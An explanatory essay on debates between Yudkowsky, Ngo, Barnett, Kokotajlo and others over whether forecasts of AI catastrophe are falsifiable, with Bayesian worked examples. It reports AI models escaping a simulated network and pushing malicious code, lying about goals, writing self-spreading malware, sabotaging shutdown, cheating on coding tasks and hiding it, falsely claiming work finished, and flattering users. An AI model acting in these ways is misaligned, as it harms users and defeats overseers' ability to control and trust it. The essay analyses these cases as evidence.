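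Today's AI systems solve many novel problems, and a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof doesn't support either man's view over the other's. Ngo had written that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general intelligence. In comments on that document, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but he did not expect one to design nanomachines by then.

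The agents' behavior loosely matches the prediction. They compare approaches, abandon unpromising ones and look for ways around obstacles, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it left its simulated network and used fake accounts to push malicious code. But developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which directly rewards results, so Yudkowsky's critics would also expect this behavior. If it has a 95 percent chance under his theory and an 85 percent chance under theirs, observing it provides only about 0.16 bits of evidence for his theory.

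A stricter test is difficult because the prediction includes the words "by default, usually, roughly" and does not name the outcomes that the AI will value. Any record of behavior maximizes some utility function, even if only one that assigns the highest value to exactly what the agent did. Greenblatt complains that AIs claim to have finished work when they haven't, but this behavior could come equally from an agent that steadily pursues approval or from a bundle of separate habits, as in shard theory. Researchers could distinguish these by measuring how an agent trades off time, money and accuracy in one set of tasks, then using those measurements to predict its choices in unfamiliar ones. If an account based on separate habits predicted the choices better, that would count against Yudkowsky.

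Yudkowsky made some nearer-term forecasts the same day, but they did not depend on the theory. He said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, and in November softened this to saying he "would not be the least bit surprised" if it happened. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, which now exist. He reasoned that nobody would need regulatory approval to release them.

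### Looking for a sharper test

The two men tried again in a conversation published in February 2022. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his model didn't lead him to expect to know such things.

Ngo then proposed an experiment in which a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 on questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair contest would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments and learn to imitate them. He did not think the contest would address the core of the dispute anyway, because rearranging other people's sentences has little to do with science. He allowed that a later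 GPT might hold its own against an economics professor with arguments it had read somewhere. He also did not rule out AI-written papers that pass peer review, since he thought little of peer review. He found a 2015 news story about three MIT students whose program wrote nonsense papers that had fooled scientific journals. Ngo replied that this position was reasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

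They came closest to an advance prediction when Ngo asked how good at science an AI could become without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that such an AI would stay below a "village idiot", and Ngo called this a strong prediction. If today's models do better than that, either Yudkowsky was wrong or the models have a good deal of general intelligence, and he gave no way to tell which. In the second case, a five-year period would begin, because he had said in the first conversation that he mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world.

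Yudkowsky had another reason not to be specific. He had ideas about what GPT-3 lacked, but he thought publishing correct ones would help people build dangerous AI, and he did not want to win an argument with wrong ones. This concern is legitimate, but he could still have proved when he made his predictions by publishing a hash of his ideas in 2021 and releasing the text once others had made the same discoveries.

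Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo could also update without the details. If learning anything specific about intelligence would make a person more pessimistic, they should become more pessimistic now. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, but only for someone who agrees that the details would have that effect, and Ngo did not. He had once found it fairly compelling that AI would take off suddenly because humans had, but he came to doubt this after learning more about how humans diverged from chimpanzees.

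### The Law of Earlier Failure

Ngo also distrusted the theory because Yudkowsky had relied too much on a powerful idea before. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it further. Deep learning then produced impressive systems without recursive self-improvement. Ngo concluded that abstractions tend to apply less well in the messy real world, and that this might also be true of consequentialism.

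Yudkowsky described his mistake differently, using what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure: people like to imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem, but they usually fail earlier, at something boring. A company may worry about serving a million users and then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, which makes its ideas about serving a million users irrelevant rather than wrong. Yudkowsky had used self-improvement as his best argument against Hanson's view that AI would not advance quickly. He missed the possibility that Hanson's view would fail sooner, and for a duller reason, when developers ran simple methods on thousands of chips.

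Yudkowsky maintained that his original argument was still correct about what he had always meant it to explain, which was how self-improvement would take AI far beyond human level, not how AI would reach that level. He could also claim some credit from the debate, since he had expected more general ability from simpler designs than Hanson had, and GPT-3 went further in that direction than even he had argued. Ngo accepted that GPT-3 favored Yudkowsky over Hanson.

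Ngo thought the difference between a messy abstraction and an irrelevant one was mainly semantic. His better point was that to forecast what will happen, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. If that premise is false, an argument that is correct about the abstraction is still wrong as an argument about the future. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

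That concession lowers the confidence the argument can support. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the argument from consequentialism, but only 70 percent sure that no surprise will make it irrelevant, can be only about 67 percent confident in its conclusion on that basis. Yudkowsky replied that his remarks about miracles already allowed for surprises, and asked why Ngo expected one there in particular. He also thinks surprises make matters worse slightly more often than not. Still, an unforeseen change had already sidelined one of his main ideas about how AI would develop, which is a reason to be less sure than he seems to be that no surprise will make this argument irrelevant.

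### The comparison with thermodynamics

Yudkowsky often compared hopeful alignment proposals to perpetual motion machines. When he talked someone out of one design, they came back with a more complicated one whose flaw was harder to follow. But he did not claim to be as certain as he could be about physics. If this were thermodynamics, he told Ngo, he would say that nobody can build such a machine, and there would be no debate.

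One reader took the comparison further, saying that if somebody exhibited an engine that seemed to beat the thermodynamic limit, the right conclusion would be that it had a hidden source of energy. Another argued that people who understand why energy is conserved can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours without conservation. This reader thought that critics of such a theory have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the theory doesn't apply to the case, and that demanding new predictions looked like a shortcut.

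Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep theories that link advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics, and nobody can accept them all just because they haven't been refuted. The theorist may be right to trust a strong intuition, but outsiders who cannot inspect it need other evidence that it is accurate.

Thermodynamics also has something that Yudkowsky's theory lacks. A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work:

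maximum efficiency = 1 − 300 / 600 = 50%

Anyone can measure an engine against that limit, but expected utility theory gives no comparable figure for how capable an AI can become before it starts to pursue its own goals.

One sympathetic reader complained that Yudkowsky and Wentworth offered no way to disprove their theory. He compared the problem to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that certain families of methods cannot settle that question, so anyone can quickly reject a proof that uses one. If Yudkowsky stated his reasons for rejecting alignment proposals as explicitly, others could apply them and try to refute them.

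Yudkowsky had asked Ngo what could convince him of the theory if it were true, and Ngo said only that deep theories help explain things in unexpected areas. Ngo later agreed that he had no detailed account of how the theory might fail, because he wasn't yet convinced that it was definite enough to be wrong.

A reader who shared most of Yudkowsky's intuitions did suggest looking at people who care mainly about helping or respecting someone else, and who accept correction without pursuing any grand outcome. If that character comes naturally to intelligent minds, training might produce it in AI. Ngo had argued something similar in the first conversation, saying that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as making paperclips. Yudkowsky thought paperclips would be much easier to train. He argued that because reality is complicated, a system that follows rules needs a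 vast number of them to do what a simple goal and a good search can do.

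## The dispute over whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can be falsified

Three years after Ngo asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions, Barnett publicly criticized MIRI as a whole on the same point. Responding to its newly announced 2024 communications strategy, he wrote that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom", which made their theories appear unfalsifiable. He thought that anyone whose model of the world supports claims as sweeping as MIRI's should be able to predict something new about the years before the catastrophe. He knew of no major prediction that MIRI had gotten right in twenty years.

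Barnett understood several people at MIRI to put the probability of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. His own estimate was below 20 percent. The odds at 80 percent are 16 times the odds at 20 percent, so the two sides differed by at least four bits of evidence, and Barnett was in effect asking MIRI what that evidence was.

One participant answered that MIRI's growing confidence proved its theory testable, because if some observations had raised that confidence, others would have had to lower it. But people can also grow more confident by thinking, as a mathematician does on finding a proof. Another participant had become more pessimistic after watching people reason badly about alignment and place their hopes in visibly flawed ideas. This participant predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could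 turn out false, but optimists who think nobody needs such a theory would make it too.

### The fuller charge of 2025

Barnett made the case at greater length in November 2025, with Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They have a financial interest in MIRI being wrong, but Barnett had made the same complaint before the company existed, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

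Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. They say that a theory of deep learning with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, and that whenever new evidence seemed to challenge their views, the two men said it had been compatible with those views all along.

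The essay also sets out a rival to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They therefore expect training to shape an AI's motives about as predictably as upbringing shapes a person's, in the way that someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. One reader objected that fine control doesn't solve the problem, because the training data fit many different sets of values and developers can't tell which one the network has acquired.

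### Reasons for naming no early test

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for thinking that their theory can be right without making distinctive predictions about the near future. Most appear in their book's online supplement, which *Resources for Introduction* offers to readers whose questions the book did not answer.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. A much weaker player can't predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as it does, but can easily predict losing to it. Radioactive decay is an even clearer case. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a quintillion.

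Barnett had called this answer a cop-out in 2024, since forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict. When someone brought up Stockfish, he asked why humans and AIs would be playing against each other, why each would form a single side, and what winning would mean. The analogy shows that a very capable system will probably get what it aims at, but the dispute is largely about what training will make it aim at. People who can predict an outcome can also usually predict some of what leads up to it. Another participant pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its color, but can say where in the sky to look for it beforehand.

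A second difficulty is that a weak system may behave well only because it is weak. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, compares trusting today's models to trusting squirrels. Squirrels reproduce well and have never invented birth control, but that is hardly evidence that they wouldn't invent it if they became much smarter. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AIs might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous.

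Barnett and colleagues object that the theory "would most naturally predict" catching AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, do. This objection misses the argument's strongest form. S.K. points out in a line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that no current model could survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by destroying humanity.

Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, made a better objection in his reply to Soares: evolution and training work so differently that nobody can infer the results of one from the results of the other. He expects that networks will easily learn human values and base decisions on them, so AI will become aligned before it becomes able to destroy civilization. If he is right, good behavior in weak models is evidence about how strong ones will behave.

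Another reason friendly conversation is poor evidence is that developers train chatbots to produce it. Learning to produce friendly text does not necessarily make a model friendly. As Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". Suppose that after training, a model that wants to help people and a model that does not would each give a friendly answer 99 percent of the time. A friendly answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of which kind of model gave it.

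Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is imperfect because people have known many coworkers and hardly any poisoners, and they have no such experience with superhuman AIs. Still, it shows that uninformative behavior gives no one a reason to change their credence and so cannot support pessimism either. Barnett and colleagues also have better evidence than friendly talk, since millions of people use these models every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, often with new tools, and seldom see anything like a plot.

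Finally, a claim can be true even if nobody yet knows how to check it. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *Titan*, a carbon-fiber submersible whose operator, OceanGate, relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company understood such hulls well enough to recognize the emergency. The *Titan* completed a few more dives safely, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. A critic who had called the hull unsafe would have been right, even without being able to say which sensor reading meant danger.

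This is their best reason. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if the claim would probably have produced evidence by now if it were true. But the *Titan* also had a critic who named a test without a mature theory. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull, and he refused to authorize tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. OceanGate fired him. Alignment theorists could likewise name an inspection that would reassure them if a model passed it.

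None of these reasons justifies great confidence. One participant in a related discussion thought that the difficulty of checking a claim is grounds for suspicion only when people also hold the claim with high confidence.

### Falsifiability as a relation between two theories

Kokotajlo, who considers his own views similar to MIRI's but less extreme, thought Barnett was misusing the concept of falsifiability. He argued that it is a relation between two theories, which are testable against each other if people can expect to see something that one makes more probable than the other does. If both assign the same probabilities to everything before the end, they are equally untestable, so an optimist cannot reject the pessimist's theory as unfalsifiable and keep their own.

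Consider three simple theories. In Doom, AI improves quickly and then kills everyone. In Boom, it improves just as quickly and everyone prospers. In Stall, it stops improving long before it is dangerous. Suppose someone wonders whether an AI will prove a famous conjecture within five years, and it does:

| Theory | Chance of a proof under the theory | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
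| Doom | 90% | 20% | 32% |
| Boom | 90% | 40% | 64% |
| Stall | 5% | 40% | 4% |

The proof favors Doom over Stall by a factor of 18 but does not favor Doom over Boom, which remains twice as probable as Doom. Doom still rises from 20 to 32 percent because Stall has become much less probable.

Kokotajlo thinks MIRI has been in roughly this position. Most people used to say that human-level AI was not coming. As the evidence accumulated, they accepted that it was, and then complained that the rest of MIRI's theory was unfalsifiable. In a 2007 MIRI blog post, one reader found the claims that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The last came true in November 2026. But the reader noted that such claims only concern what is possible, so a model's failure to do these things could not have refuted them.

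The same reader objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. If Jesus came again tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he never will, but if he did not, that would refute neither that theory nor the theory that he someday will. In the usual sense of the word, which is close to Popper's, only the theory that he will never come again is falsifiable within a finite time. "AI will someday kill everyone" and "AI will never kill everyone" differ in the same way.

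Kokotajlo answered that every day without a return is slight evidence against one. How slight depends on the yearly chance of a return, and unless the believer supplies that number, nobody can say how much the wait should count. If the chance is 5 percent a year, ten uneventful years have a likelihood ratio of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, which lowers a credence of 50 percent to 37 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the same ten years lower it only to 49.7 percent. Under MIRI's theory, the danger begins only when AI becomes strong enough, so uneventful years before that point are little or no evidence against it.

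The reader also compared three theories about the sky: that it is green, that it is not green, and that it could be either. No observation could contradict the third, so it is unfalsifiable in the usual sense. Kokotajlo considers it testable against the other two because they give different probabilities. Suppose "could be either" means a 50 percent chance of green. When the sky turns out to be blue, the odds of "not green" relative to "could be either" double. Evidence can therefore count against a vague theory, but only if its supporters are willing to state it as a probability.

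Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for comparing theories, since scientists rarely refute anything with a single observation. It does not excuse people who avoid giving probabilities, and Kokotajlo did not intend it to. He thinks falsifiability is also a good standard for judging people, based on whether they look for bets and specific predictions on which they differ from others. By that standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who work on AI risk, and he thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo's views are close to MIRI's, but Barnett said he would not tend to call them unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

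### The six observations

Although Yudkowsky and Soares expect to learn little from weak systems, they do cite current models in support of their theory. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical conditions, so people should look at unusual ones. They list six observations:

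1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic believed the released version behaved roughly like other models, though its rare extreme actions were still more common than in earlier ones.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
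3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, xAI's chatbot, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the sixth especially telling. When asked, the models readily explain that feeding someone's delusions is harmful, but they do it anyway. This shows that a model can know what is right without acting on it, but not what drives the model instead. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it may lose track of that knowledge six hours into a conversation.

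They conclude that the list looks just like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviors are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person and a wild antisemite. They think a "human drives" theory explains the list better, and add that such behavior is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

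The two sides compare alien drives with different alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list this bad had a 50 percent chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 60 percent if they have human ones, and 10 percent if making them nice is easy. The list would then favor alien drives over easy niceness (by 5 to 1), as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and slightly favor human drives over alien ones, as Barnett and colleagues claim. Both claims can be right, although each side writes as if its own comparison settled the dispute.

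Better evidence of strangeness comes from outside the list. S.K. mentions a persona of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about them on Reddit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Claude that repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them, and they report that GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models rate as delightful. Few humans have drives like these. S.K. also thinks Grok's behavior was less human than it looks, because the instruction that allegedly triggered it was only to not shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and hardly anyone would respond to that by playing a robotic Hitler.

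A third explanation is that the models do what their instructions seem to call for. *Alignment will happen by default* cites an experiment in which a model could trade on inside information. The rate of misbehavior fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that a model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and noted that Steve Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AIs would resist shutdown. But when Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, investigated, he found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can tell how much of the alarming behavior is role-play.

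It is also unclear how much the risk depends on whether AIs have human or alien drives. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. S.K. replies that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real-world use, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

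### What each side would have had to say beforehand

Yudkowsky and Soares compiled their list after the events. For it to count as a successful prediction, they would have had to say beforehand how often they expected such failures. Suppose they had given each new model a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, and optimists had given it 2 percent. One failure would then favor Yudkowsky and Soares by 5 to 1, while one well-behaved model would favor the optimists by only about 1.09 to 1. They could therefore consistently give a failure much more weight than a well-behaved model, but they would have to accept that about 19 well-behaved models cancel out one failure. Without such numbers, nobody can say whether the record since 2023 favors them.

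To get evidence for *alien* drives, they would have had to name behavior that no human motive explains. They could have predicted, for instance, that most models, if allowed to choose freely what to do, would settle on activities that humans find pointless. The behavior would also have to persist after developers clarified the instructions, since otherwise confusion or role-play would explain it equally well.

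The human-drives theory is also hard to falsify. Language models learn from so much human writing, including fiction about murderous robots, that almost anything they do will have some human precedent. If Barnett and colleagues want the theory to be more testable than the one they criticize, they should say which AI behavior they would call alien. The spirals look like a reasonable candidate.

Their optimism about safety could also be tested. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* interprets them as expecting safety research to work, not as calling it unnecessary. Their evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI deployed them, observed problems and patched them. They could have predicted how far this trend would continue, for example by stating how much rarer and milder serious failures would be in each new generation of models.

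### Replies and proposed tests in 2026

In January 2026 a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter objected that it dismissed arguments merely because they were not empirical. Another argued that many dangerous behaviors will not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for worrying about them has to be logical. If a person can devise a way to deceive an AI's trainers, a superhuman model might too, even if no current model can. This is a fair reason to take deception seriously, but it does not establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent or 90 percent. A third commenter thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

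Another participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives dated probabilities as a basis for disagreement, including an 85 percent chance that an AI would score over 90 percent on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of August 2026. Such forecasts test whether AI is improving quickly. In the example above, they would distinguish Stall from the other two theories but not Doom from Boom.

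Barnett and colleagues came closer to a useful test when they wrote that the most plausible future risks from AI have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. A serious incident of a wholly new kind would count against that claim. The Claude Mythos 5 hacking incident mostly fits it, since it was a form of cheating. But the incident was much more harmful than cheating on a coding test, and they had not said how severe they expected such failures to become.

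The two sides may find it easiest to make different predictions about how severe failures will be. If developers can keep finding and fixing faults, as Barnett and colleagues expect, serious failures should become rarer and milder as models improve. Greenblatt forecast that the worst failures would become more severe. To test these predictions properly, the two sides would need to agree on a scale of harm and on how to account for models that behave well because they suspect they are being tested.

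## Why agreed cruxes rarely settle disputes

Even if the two sides agreed on a scale of harm, the loser might not concede. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture published by Edge, Kahneman recalls a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed an experiment, and she agreed in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it fitted her view. When she designed a test of his theory and he lost, he rejected the result too. People can explain surprises they could not anticipate, which Kahneman called the benefit of 15 extra IQ points.

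There are at least seven reasons people might keep a view after it fails a test, and some are respectable. How they respond to the failed prediction gives some idea of which reason applies.

| Possible reason | What the person does after a failed prediction |
|---|---|
| The view rests on many weak reasons | Moves a little, about as far as they said they would |
| The measurable question has drifted from the real one | Accepts the result but says it was about something else |
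| An auxiliary assumption can take the blame | Keeps the theory and gives up the assumption |
| The parties disagree about what experiments can show | Barely moves, and said so beforehand |
| The parties use different concepts | Disputes whether the predicted event happened |
| The answer comes too late | Concedes when it no longer matters |
| Loyalty and reputation hold the view in place | Moves less than they said they would, especially in public |

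### How many reasons a view rests on

Lewis thought that a careful person's credence usually depends on many considerations, so one answer should hardly move it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The September 2026 revision analyzes what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. Language models broke each argument into premises, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling the other disagreements would not remove it.

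The 7,477 pairs of arguments contained 12,761 roots, or about 1.7 per pair, so settling one would often leave another unresolved. But if every pair had at least one root, at least 29 percent of pairs had exactly one. Only 6 percent of all the conclusions in the study rested on more than one line of argument. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagreed on seven points, four of which depended on a fifth, whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

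These arguments look more fragile than Lewis's account suggests, but people leave out a lot when they speak. The reasons they give also may not be what sustains the belief. Kahneman describes experiments in which people guessed which suicide notes were genuine and were told how well they had done. Those who received good marks came to think of themselves as more empathetic, and they still thought so after the experimenters explained that the marks had been mixed up. After other researchers discredited many of the studies behind a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result.

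Lewis and Kahneman both give reasons to expect small changes of mind, but on Lewis's account people should be able to say beforehand how small. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists who read about published findings that other teams were going to retest. Some predicted how much various results would change their beliefs. When they saw the real results, at least a year later, their beliefs changed about as much as they had predicted, though less than they should have according to a Bayesian model if they trusted the new studies. That favors Lewis's account, at least where people are judging a specific finding. The remedy is then to ask people in advance how much each result would change their minds, and to test several considerations without expecting any one to settle the dispute.

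### Agreed words with different meanings

People can interpret even a numerical estimate differently. In a published chat with Soares, Ronny Fernandez said he used to put the odds of an AI turning out aligned by default at about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. One reader called this insane, because Fernandez had since changed his estimate by thousands of orders of magnitude, and a shift that large should almost never happen. Soares replied that they had been counting the ways a program could turn out, not offering betting odds, and that neither of them would bet at odds near those. He also thought Fernandez had counted wrongly, because he should have counted how much information it takes to specify human values given the training data, not from scratch.

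People can also use the same word for different concepts. Another reader found shard theory confusing because Pope described values as influences that depend on context, while the reader had learned from Yudkowsky to think of values as something like a utility function. Two people with these different concepts could agree to test whether a network "values" cheese and then disagree about what its behavior showed.

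Koçak and colleagues found that such differences were rarely the root of a disagreement about existential risk. They compared each type's share of the disagreements with its share of the premises, because people disagree more often about things they mention more often.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
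| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5% | about 4% |

The 4 percent may be too low. Speakers left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them, and a difference in concepts can look like a disagreement about causes. The main division Koçak and colleagues found was over whether AI is an artifact that its makers can anticipate and control, or a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. That is partly a disagreement about what AI is. Still, judging by the figures, better definitions would probably resolve only a small part of the dispute.

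The remedy is to decide borderline cases before the result arrives. Replacing the contested word with an experiment also helps. For example, Soares's argument relied on there being many different ways for a model to do well in training, so a reader suggested training many models and checking whether they behave alike in new situations.

### Questions that drift

Theorists usually start with a question nobody can answer by measurement and reword it until somebody can. Each rewording may seem harmless, but it makes the answer weaker evidence about the original claim. Suppose that claim is either true or false, and a measurable question has an 80 percent chance of giving the matching answer in either case. The answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 2 bits of evidence. If the parties replace that question with an easier one whose answer matches the first question's answer 80 percent of the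 time, the new answer matches the original claim only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and provides 1.1 bits. A third rewording of the same kind leaves 0.6 bits.

The olympiad bet is the clearest case in alignment. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff but ended up betting on a mathematics contest. Neither had to behave badly for this to happen. They were looking for a question that would resolve soon and on which they gave different probabilities, and a question can meet both requirements without being close to the original dispute.

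Christiano's list of updates shows how to limit the harm done by rewording a crux. After each rewording, both parties can state their credence in the *original* claim if the answer were yes and if it were no. If each person's two numbers are nearly the same, the question is no longer worth asking.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

Someone can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction, and there is a formula for how strongly. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, considers a result that contradicts a theory combined with an auxiliary assumption, but is what one would expect if either were false. If the two are independent, the new credence in the theory is:

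P(theory | failure) = P(theory) × (1 − P(assumption)) / (1 − P(theory) × P(assumption))

If a theorist is 90 percent confident in the theory and 50 percent confident in the assumption, the failure lowers confidence in the theory only to 82 percent, but lowers confidence in the assumption to 9 percent. If both started at 90 percent, both would fall to 47 percent. Gershman stresses that people who protect a well-supported theory in this way are reasoning correctly, and that no hidden motive is needed to explain it.

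But each excuse should still lower a theorist's confidence in the theory. In this model, every failure multiplies the odds of the theory by one minus the credence in the blamed assumption. Suppose a theorist at 90 percent loses four tests and each time blames a different assumption that had seemed 50 percent likely to be true. The odds halve four times, so the theorist should end at 36 percent. Staying at 90 percent would be a mistake, even if each excuse was reasonable.

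This mistake is easy to make because people get better at explaining away a result once they know it, which Kahneman likened to gaining 15 IQ points. Before a test, they reason forward from their theory and can't easily see how it could produce the unwelcome result, so they provisionally accept the test as fair. Afterward they reason backward from the result, and it is much easier to find an assumption that reconciles it with their theory. They don't feel they are refusing to admit an error, because the only error they see is not noticing earlier that the experiment proved nothing.

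One remedy is to settle the assumption first. For example, researchers can try to establish whether a model recognized that it was being tested before asking whether it behaved well because it is aligned. Another is to have both sides imagine, before the experiment, that the result went against them, and write down their best explanation for it. If either explanation is plausible, the experiment needs changing.

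### Disagreement about what experiments can show

Late in 2021, a machine-learning researcher predicted in an online discussion that a typical MIRI researcher would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would. He expected the gap to be so large for most experiments that the MIRI researcher would not think them worth running. He offered to bet on this or to pick some experiments to check it. A participant who knew MIRI's views mostly agreed, but suspected that MIRI was pessimistic about alignment research in general, including theory. The researcher replied that he was more pessimistic than MIRI about one line of its theoretical work. His reply suggests the disagreement was at least partly about experiments.

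He gave the example of whether larger models do better or worse on data unlike their training data. Experts would have bet on both sides, and he had wrongly predicted "worse". He thought the answer was informative because it showed that networks generalize better than he had expected. A participant on MIRI's side replied that neither answer had any clear relevance to alignment. The participant argued that any AI with general intelligence will have to generalize well, and that the real problem is that its abilities may generalize better than its good behavior.

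MIRI's defender also described a deeper impasse, in which Yudkowsky learns almost nothing about alignment from an experiment whether or not he can predict its result. If he predicts it correctly, others may say the experiment was useful because it confirmed his intuition, but he could answer that he was already confident enough. If he can't predict it, he is likely to say that the experiment is irrelevant because today's systems differ too much from the ones that matter.

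When people disagree about how strong a piece of evidence would be, that disagreement affects which results can bring their estimates closer together. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent and a pessimist puts it at 90 percent. The optimist thinks an experiment would have a likelihood ratio of 4 whichever way it came out, and the pessimist thinks the ratio would be 1.1.

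| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 20% | 90% | 70 |
| After an alarming result | 50% | 90.8% | 41 |
| After a reassuring result | 5.9% | 89.1% | 83 |

A reassuring result moves the two theorists further apart, so only a worrying result can bring them much closer. Both would be updating exactly in line with their own likelihood ratios, so neither is being stubborn.

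Kahneman accepted challenges to his theories only from experiments done his way, and he admitted that he was unreasonably stubborn about it. He also preferred facts to theory and favored certain styles of explanation, preferences he traced back to his early twenties. Some philosophers call disputes "deep disagreements" when they are over principles so basic that there is nothing more fundamental to appeal to.

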